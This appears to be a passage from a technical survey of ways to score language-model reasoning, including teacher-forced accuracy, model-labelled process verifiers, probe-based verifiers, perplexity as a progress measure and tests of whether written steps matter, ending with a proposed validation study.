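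*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced human labellers with sampled continuations, as in the 36-fold example above. Its training set had about 440,000 solutions. At the example's 252 trillion operations per solution, labelling them would take the chip described earlier about 100 hours at full speed, and several times longer in practice. That is far cheaper than 9,000 hours of skilled work, but the labels are less reliable because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one.

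*SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, uses reference solutions to further reduce the tokens and time needed to label steps. It prompts a language model with the problem, the reference solution and the solution to be labelled. For each step, the model outputs the corresponding parts of the reference, an explanation of whether the step is right, and a label. One step may correspond to several reference steps, which allows for solutions that combine or split them. On MATH, this took an average of 4,591 tokens and 15.5 seconds, compared with 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds for sampled continuations.

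In a check of only 86 solutions, SPARE and sampling each agreed with hand-made labels about 76% of the time on MATH and 87% on GSM8K. SPARE rarely rejected a correct step but accepted more wrong ones than sampling, which rejected correct steps more often.

Verifiers trained on these model-made labels were poor at locating errors. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, a SPARE verifier with 3 billion parameters accepted 89.2% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 16.0% of the flawed ones. The *Math-Shepherd* verifier, with 7 billion parameters, found it in 18.0%, and a verifier of the same size trained on PRM800K found it in 48.0%. The verifiers also have different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Model-made labels can be good if more computation goes into them. Rahman and colleagues, for example, checked every solution 16 times.

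SPARE is a close alternative to teacher-forced accuracy because it also needs a reference solution. With an 8-billion-parameter model, processing 4,591 tokens takes about 73 trillion operations, roughly ten times as many as the forced pass in the example. The extra computation lets the tester evaluate the solution that the model actually wrote, even if it takes a different route from the reference.

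### Verifiers that reuse the model's own computation

While a model writes a solution, it computes internal states for every token. Two recent methods train a small add-on to estimate correctness from these states, so they don't need a second large model.

ReProbe is a separate network with fewer than 10 million parameters. To train one for Qwen3-8B, Ni and colleagues sampled three solutions to each of 10,800 problems. They then gave the correct answers to either Qwen3-8B itself or a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and had it label the steps. Training took about four hours on one GPU. The paper gives the price of the DeepSeek-R1 labels as about $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another.

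The table shows how well different scores ranked wrong steps above right ones in Qwen3-8B's solutions. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, on which 1 is perfect:

| Score | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Perplexity of the step | 0.160 | 0.369 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.667 |

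Perplexity under the model that wrote the step takes almost no extra compute, but it was almost useless. In mathematics, ReProbe nearly matched a process reward model about 750 times its size, and it beat that model in other domains, where the larger model had no special training. ReProbe compared less well on Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on, scoring 0.631 in mathematics against 0.748 for the same process reward model. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reference labels for the test on Qwen3-8B, and it agreed with human labels on about 95% of the PRM800K steps the researchers checked.

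ReProbe saves less time than its small size suggests. It scored 500 solutions in 13 seconds, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B took 34 seconds on the same set. Some other process reward models similar in size to the Qwen model took more than five minutes, which Ni and colleagues attribute to differences in the software. Using ReProbe first and sending only doubtful steps to a process reward model avoided 56% of the larger model's evaluations on MATH without lowering the score.

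In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a special token to the end of an unfinished solution. The model processes this token with slightly altered weights, using the internal states it has already stored for the earlier text, and a small network turns the result into a score from 0 to 1. Each score therefore takes about as much computation as processing one token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring all ten steps of the example would take 0.14 trillion operations, a fiftieth of the number needed for a forced pass. The method can also score every position of a finished solution in one parallel pass.

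Training needs no step labels. For a solution of $T$ tokens, the target at token $t$ is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (y - 0.5)\frac{t}{T}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Halfway through a failed solution, the target is 0.25 even if the first error comes much later. The score is therefore a forecast of the final answer more than a judgement of any particular step.

The score works well as a forecast. With 128 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, majority voting gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 75.4% accuracy. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the attempts and weighting the remaining votes by score raised this to 83.3%. Zhuang and colleagues also report that abandoning weak attempts early saves up to 90% of generated tokens, but this reduces accuracy. Dropping half of the remaining attempts every 300 tokens gave 67.0% accuracy.

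Both add-ons work only with the model they were trained for, so a tester comparing 14 models would have to train an add-on for each. Teacher-forced accuracy needs no training for a new model. Unsupervised process reward models still require training, though without labels. Chunk-Level Guided Generation avoids training but runs a second, larger model.

### What reference solutions cost

Established benchmarks often come with reference solutions. Rizvi and colleagues, for example, reused the written solutions in GSM8K and MATH for SPARE. Other collections, such as DAPO17K, the set of harder problems on which Zhuang and colleagues trained their verifier, have answers but no human-written reasoning, so researchers must produce solutions before they can compute teacher-forced accuracy on them.

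For new problems, an expert has to write each solution and preferably have someone check it. If this takes an hour per problem, a 500-problem test takes 500 hours, or 1,000 with a second route for each problem. The tester can then reuse the references for any number of models, so they suit a fixed test. But each reference covers only one problem, so a trained verifier is better for a stream of new problems because it can score solutions to problems that nobody has solved by hand. Model-written references are much cheaper, but they have the style bias described earlier.

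### Which models a tester can score

The single pass requires the model's predictions at every position of a text the tester supplies. Chatbots normally return only the text they write. Many programming interfaces can also return probabilities, but probabilities for newly written tokens alone aren't enough.

The test can be run with vLLM, a widely used open program for running language models. Its `prompt_logprobs` setting returns the log-probabilities of the leading candidates at each position of the input, which here is the problem and its reference solution. As of November 2026, a second setting skips positions before a chosen point, such as the end of the problem, and a third returns the probabilities of particular tokens, which is useful for comparing 28 with 21. vLLM can also force a model to generate a prescribed sequence while recording the model's real probabilities. This is literally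 teacher forcing, but it is slower than a single pass because it processes one token at a time.

*Additional Outputs*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software, lists similar options and recommends one for scoring the likelihood of an input. A tester can therefore score any model with public weights, provided the software supports it and the hardware can hold it.

A closed model runs on its provider's servers, so the single-pass test is possible only if the provider returns probabilities for supplied text. Many services copy OpenAI's interface, but a compatible interface need not include this feature. *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, documentation from the chip maker FuriosaAI, describes the probabilities of generated tokens as standard and those of input tokens as an extension from vLLM.

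Without them, a tester can sometimes send one request per position, each with a longer piece of the reference than the last, and ask for a single token. For the 500-token solution, the model would read about 125,000 tokens, 250 times as many as in one pass, unless the provider stores the repeated part. Testing only the result of each step cuts this to ten requests and under 3,000 tokens. Either way, the interface has to let the model continue the supplied text. If the interface treats the text as a user message, the model may comment on the solution instead of predicting its next token.

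## Evidence that the score tracks reasoning

Whether teacher-forced accuracy measures reasoning is a separate question from how cheaply a tester can compute it. Genuine reasoning here means that a model produces a step because the problem and the earlier steps support it, and not because it recalls the solution or follows a common pattern of words. For the score to measure that, four things would have to be true:

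- Agreement: steps with low scores are the ones that the model gets wrong in its own solutions.
- Planted errors: a mistake inserted into a solution changes the model's predictions at the tokens that the mistake affects, and hardly anywhere else.
- Prediction: a model with a higher forced score solves more problems when it runs freely.
- Causal role: the model's predictions depend on the steps before them, and its answers depend on the steps it writes.

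The evidence for prediction is fairly good, as long as the score is averaged over many problems. The evidence for the other three is thin or mixed, and most of it concerns related scores rather than accuracy against a reference solution.

### Agreement with human labels

A direct test of agreement needs human experts to mark each step in the model's own solutions. The tester would also run the forced pass over reference solutions to the same problems. If the score tracks reasoning, a model that misses the 28 in the museum reference should also tend to get the children's tickets wrong in its own solution.

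No published study appears to have checked the score against the correctness of single steps. Gulati and colleagues compared their score with final-answer accuracy across models, which doesn't test single steps. Large collections of step labels exist, such as *PRMBench* (2025), which has 83,456. But the labels are for a fixed set of solutions, so they suit verifiers that read a solution. They don't show where the model under test goes wrong.

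The closest evidence comes from measures of a model's uncertainty about its own text. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy rises sharply where a solution first goes wrong, and that invalid segments have higher entropy on average than valid ones (p < 0.001).

A difference in averages can be highly statistically significant and still be of little use for finding errors. Suppose entropy is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.50 for wrong steps and 0.40 for right ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. With 5,000 steps in each group, the difference is ten times its standard error, but a randomly chosen wrong step has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one only 56% of the time. A similar overlap may explain why Ni and colleagues found that ranking steps by perplexity was barely better than random in mathematics.

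A useful score also has to beat rules that ignore what a step contains. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to difficult mathematics problems and marked 58% of the steps correct. All three models tended to make errors in the middle of a solution, after a few steps. In *MPBench* (2025), which combines text and images, errors were similarly most common at step 4. A rule that flags middle steps would therefore do better than chance without using their content. Length is another confounder, since Chegini and Feizi found that longer steps get higher mean likelihoods.

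The overall share of right verdicts can also mislead. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), the process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 93.0% of the wrong steps but accepted only 22.7% of the correct ones. At the same rates, it would be right 52% of the time on the mix of correct and wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, while a rule that accepts every step would be right 58% of the time. A study of agreement should therefore report separate rates for correct and wrong steps.

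### Planted errors

This test runs the model over two copies of a solution, one correct and one with a single wrong number or inference. The model should assign a lower total probability to the incorrect copy, and the drop should occur at the tokens that contain the error.

The tokens that should become less probable depend on how the rest of the solution treats the error. Suppose the tester changes only "4 × 7 = 28" to "4 × 7 = 21", so the next line still reads "36 + 28 = 64". The 21 should become less probable, and so should the 28 in the next line, because it no longer matches the line above. If the tester also carries the new value forward, the next line reads "36 + 21 = 57". That line is correct arithmetic, so only the first 21 should lose much probability.

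*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) gives a recipe of the second kind. It takes correct GSM8K solutions and plants six kinds of error: a wrong calculation, a random number, a wrong operator, a valid number in the wrong place, an unnecessary step and a missing step. It then recalculates the later values so that each solution ends in a wrong answer. The paper uses these corrupted solutions for training experiments, but a tester could also use them for a forced pass.

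To measure where the change falls, let $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ be the log-probabilities of the token at position $i$ in the two copies, and let $D$ be the set of tokens that the error ought to affect. The share of the change that falls on those tokens is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in D} |\lambda_i - \lambda_i'|}{\sum_{i} |\lambda_i - \lambda_i'|}$$

This adapts a measure from *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* by Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), who used perplexity instead of log-probability. They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on language rather than mathematics, using pairs of texts that differed in one or a few "pivotal" words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model passed if the correct text had the lower perplexity. They then measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from the pivotal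 words.

They began with a check on the method, using lists of nonsense words in which a single real word appeared or didn't. Most of the difference fell on that word, as it should. The results on real sentences were weaker:

| Task | Share of the shift on pivotal words |
|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement (herself or himself) | At most about half |
| Living or non-living nouns (respected by some waitresses or some picture) | At most about half |
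| Ambiguous sentences | The largest, and for some pairs all of it |
| Stereotypes (the rich or the poor) | Up to about half, with some on the final full stop |

These shares come from a stricter version of the measure, which subtracts the change at a typical token and checks that the shift is in the right direction. Accuracy wasn't correlated with the plain share. On pronoun agreement and ambiguity, models could usually choose the right text even though much of the difference lay elsewhere.

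Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the expected ones. That is probably right, but some of the difference in probability can legitimately fall on tokens after the changed word, because those tokens have a different prefix. For example, a model may reasonably give a lower probability to ending an odd sentence than to ending a normal one at the same point. The result matters most for the test described earlier, in which a model chooses between a correct step and a corrupted copy. The model can choose correctly for a reason that has little to do with the error, so the tester should also check which tokens account for the difference in probability.

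The affected tokens are easier to list in mathematics, because the calculations show which values depend on which. Li and colleagues made a similar distinction for errors that models make on their own, using a language model to pick out the tokens that independently made a step wrong and ignore those that were wrong only because of earlier tokens. But no study of teacher-forced accuracy on worked solutions seems to have measured the share of tokens affected.

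Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted errors in chains of reasoning and had 13 models finish the problems. Wrong arithmetic reduced the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, while unnecessary steps reduced it by at most 6%. Wrong arithmetic affected larger models far less, but unit-conversion errors still reduced the accuracy of mid-sized models by more than 5%.

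A large drop in accuracy after a wrong number is planted in an earlier step shows that the model uses the earlier steps. A small drop is ambiguous, since the model may have corrected the error or never relied on that step. A teacher-forced pass could help distinguish these cases, because a model that can detect the error should give the planted number a very low probability.

### Predicting free-running results

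The best evidence that teacher-forced scores predict problem solving comes from training new models. Developers want to know which training data will produce good reasoning before they pay to train a large model, so they train small ones first. But small models solve so few problems that their accuracy is mostly noise. On MATH500, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy drifted downward during training while larger models improved.

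Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, replaced accuracy with a forced score called rBridge. A strong model writes a solution to each problem, and the small model reads it under teacher forcing. The loss at each token is then multiplied by a weight:

$$\text{loss}_i = -\log P_{\text{small}}(s_i \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}) \times w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the strong model's probability for that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Koh and colleagues average it over letters because the two models may split words differently. Tokens count most when the strong model gave them a high probability, and little when it could easily have written something else. This is nearly the opposite of the rule in Dong and colleagues' tests, which kept only high-entropy tokens. Koh and colleagues have a different aim, which is to remove the effect of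 wording choices, but their weights probably also reduce the influence of real decisions about method.

They tested the score in three ways:

- They ranked 25 training datasets using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. On two benchmarks of science and commonsense questions, the score put 80.8% of pairs in the same order as the accuracy of a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The best rival measure needed at least 100 times as much computation to do as well.
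- They followed a 1-billion-parameter model and larger ones through training on the same data, and used the small model's score to predict the larger models' accuracy on six benchmarks. For models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, the average error on held-out points was about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.
- They took the relationship found on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another, where it predicted the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model with low error.

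The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Loss falls and accuracy rises during training, so almost any measure that changes smoothly would correlate with accuracy, and most held-out points lie between points used to fit the curve. The ranking of datasets and the transfer to new data are better evidence, because a shared trend over training can't explain them.

Koh and colleagues also found that, across five benchmarks, the small model's loss was 74.7% lower on the strong model's solutions than on the benchmarks' own reference text. Where the loss was high, it was at least as noisy as accuracy. Human-written references may therefore be fairer for comparing finished models, as suggested two sections earlier, but worse for tracking small ones.

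*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) applies the same idea at a much larger scale, arguing that AI developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants or problem solvers, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

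If the figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical token probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. An average over code hides a lot of variation, so a small improvement in it can come with a large change in what a model can do.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If loss tracked ability closely, broad measures of ability should have started improving faster at about the same time.

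Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a later METR note about the mismatch between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Two indices of ability show no corresponding break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A teacher-forced pass gives a model no chance to use them, because it has to predict each token immediately.

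That fits a limitation in Pachocki's own account: reasoning in writing doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Kaplan (2026) makes a related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, when models learn to solve science problems and write code.

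Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that reasoning models with public weights improved over time even when the perplexity of the base model stayed the same. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose an estimated 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore wouldn't show up in the loss. The estimate was similar for code, web pages and other text.

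These studies are about a model's average ability, and a score can predict that average well but still be a poor measure of single steps. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* shows this gap within one experiment. A model reads part of a physics or mathematics paper, up to the middle of an equation, and writes a forecast of the rest. A second model then scores the true ending twice, once with the forecast in its prefix and once with the same amount of ordinary text from the paper.

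Across 1,363 equations, every tested model's forecasts raised the likelihood of the true ending more than ordinary text did, and each model did better on average when it reasoned for longer. But with one of the two scoring models, although GPT-5.5 had a higher average at high reasoning effort than at medium effort, it did better on fewer than half of the equations. Comparing the two settings on a single equation would therefore have given the wrong answer more often than the right one, so the paper recommends the measure only for comparing averages.

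A teacher-forced score probably has the same limits. An average over thousands of steps can rank models even if each step's mark is very noisy, because the noise largely cancels. Averaging doesn't help a tester who wants to know whether a model can take one particular step.

### Whether the written steps matter

Even if a model's written steps are all correct, they explain its answer only if the answer depends on them. Researchers test this dependence by removing steps or cutting the reasoning short.

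Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did the first with 16 models. They removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and checked whether it reached the same answer, which they call sufficiency. If the answer depends on a chain of steps, necessity should be high and sufficiency low. On GSM8K problems, the models differed enormously:

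| Model | Answer changes when one sentence is missing | Answer stays the same with one sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't improve accuracy and no single step matters. The low figures alone don't show that reasoning is decorative, because a model may do without any one sentence and still need the rest. For example, if someone deletes "4 × 7 = 28" from the museum solution, the next line still contains the 28.

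The bound they use to rule this out doesn't do so. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, necessity can be at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on a test of judging film reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But under that bound, a necessity of 0.1% implies that $k$ is at most 1,000, and two routes are enough to explain it. If either route leads to the answer by itself, removing a step from one of them doesn't change the answer.

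Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the mathematics problems right when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could write out its reasoning, so the written reasoning clearly matters. Yet it usually gave the same answer when it had only one sentence of that reasoning. One sentence can rarely hold a whole calculation, so the model was probably redoing the missing work. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their estimate is biased if a model compensates in this way. High necessity is therefore good evidence that a model uses its steps, but low necessity is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

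They also conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes steps matter, since o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models had that training. But the models they compared differ in many other ways. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a better test, which compared the same model before and after such training.

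They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for right answers only. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point, $p_k$, with the probability after the full reasoning, $p_T$:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.95 before it writes anything, and the probability never changes, CIR is zero.

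Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. A second measure was whether another language model, given the reasoning with the answer removed, reached the same conclusion with and without the question. This measure fell on 17 tasks. In matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

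Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need reasoning for many of these tasks. To check, they trained it to answer directly, and on tasks where both measures had ended low, this worked about as well as training it with reasoning. Briefly training the model on good worked solutions before the reinforcement learning raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward. The models are small and the tasks are mostly puzzles, but the experiment shows that rewarding right answers can weaken the link between a model's steps and its answer.

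This limits every score of written steps, including those from process reward models and human markers. If the model settled on its answer before writing the steps, a flawless derivation doesn't show how it reached that answer, and an error in a step may not have affected the answer.

Teacher-forced accuracy against a reference partly avoids the problem, because it tests the model's predictions directly instead of its account of how it got an answer. But a model can also predict a step correctly without reasoning, for example by recalling the answer. Changing the numbers helps to separate reasoning from recall. If a child's ticket costs 8 instead of 7 throughout, a model that correctly predicted 28, 64 and 16 should now predict 32, 68 and 12. This test comes closer to the definition of genuine reasoning than any other here, because it checks whether predictions follow from the problem and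 the earlier steps. It still can't show that the model would take the same steps when generating freely.

### A validation study

One study could run all four tests on the same problems and models. A pilot could use the first-error labels in ProcessBench. A tester could take the models with public weights that wrote ProcessBench's solutions and run forced passes over reference solutions to the same problems. The only manual work would be matching each labelled error to a step in the reference solution. The problems are public, so recall could inflate the scores, but a clear failure in the pilot would make the full study unnecessary.

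The main study needs problems written after the models' training ended. A reasonable size is 400 problems with checkable answers. Each would have two reference solutions by different people, using different methods where possible. Eight open models from at least four families would each write one solution to each problem by greedy decoding and eight by sampling.

For 200 of the problems and four of the models, two experts would compare each model's greedy solution with one of the references. For each reference step, they would record whether the model did the equivalent work correctly, made a new mistake, carried forward an earlier one or took another route. With eight steps per reference, each expert would make 6,400 judgements, which would take about 53 hours at 30 seconds each. If the models make new mistakes on 10% of the steps, the study would have about 640 errors to analyse.

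The researchers should set the scoring rule before they see any results. For example, a step might pass if the model predicts every operator and every result correctly. The baselines are the length of the step, its position, the size of its numbers, the model's entropy and the share of the other seven models that miss the same step. The last baseline matters most because some steps are hard for every model, and a score that detects only this shared difficulty isn't evidence about the model being tested.

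**Statistics.** A logistic regression can show what the forced score adds. For model $j$ and step $k$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mistake}_{jk})}{1 - P(\text{mistake}_{jk})} = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot \text{baselines}_{jk} + \gamma \cdot \text{miss}_{jk}$$

where $\text{miss}_{jk}$ is 1 if the model fails the step under teacher forcing. Position should enter as a set of categories, because errors peak in the middle of solutions. The researchers would fit the model on some problems and test it on others, with and without the last term.

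The area under the precision-recall curve is a suitable measure of success. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses it for a similar purpose because failure rates in its experiments ranged from 5% to 84%, and the more common AUROC can be high when failures are rare even if most alarms are false. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, since steps from the same problem aren't independent. The researchers also need a threshold for the regression's output to report separate rates for right and wrong steps. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) sets the threshold for its perplexity baseline on separate validation data, choosing the value that maximizes the sum of the two rates.

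**Controls.** Each reference would also have copies with the six kinds of planted error, copies with harmless rewording and copies with consistently changed numbers. The models would read all of them under teacher forcing and continue some of them freely. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) offers a good design for the free continuations. It plants an error in the first 100 tokens of a solution, lets the model finish, and reports the model's success as a percentage of its success without the error. It tests both openings that the model wrote and openings from elsewhere. The openings from elsewhere matter here because teacher forcing always uses text the model didn't write.

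The researchers should also state in advance which results would count against the score. The thresholds below are judgement calls:

| Test | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Adding the forced score to the baselines raises the area under the curve by less than 0.05 |
| Planted errors | Harmless rewording lowers the score as much as real errors do, or less than half of the change falls on the affected tokens |
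| Prediction | Within a single model, the score doesn't predict which problems it solves once difficulty for the other models is taken into account |
| Causal role | In more than a fifth of cases, a prediction that was right in the original is wrong after the numbers change |
| Any of the four | The result disappears when the tester uses the second reference |

A mixed outcome is quite likely and would still be useful. If the score passed on prediction across models but failed on agreement, developers could use it to compare models or training data but shouldn't use it to locate errors. If it passed on agreement but failed when the numbers changed, it would be identifying steps a model hasn't memorized rather than steps it can't work out.
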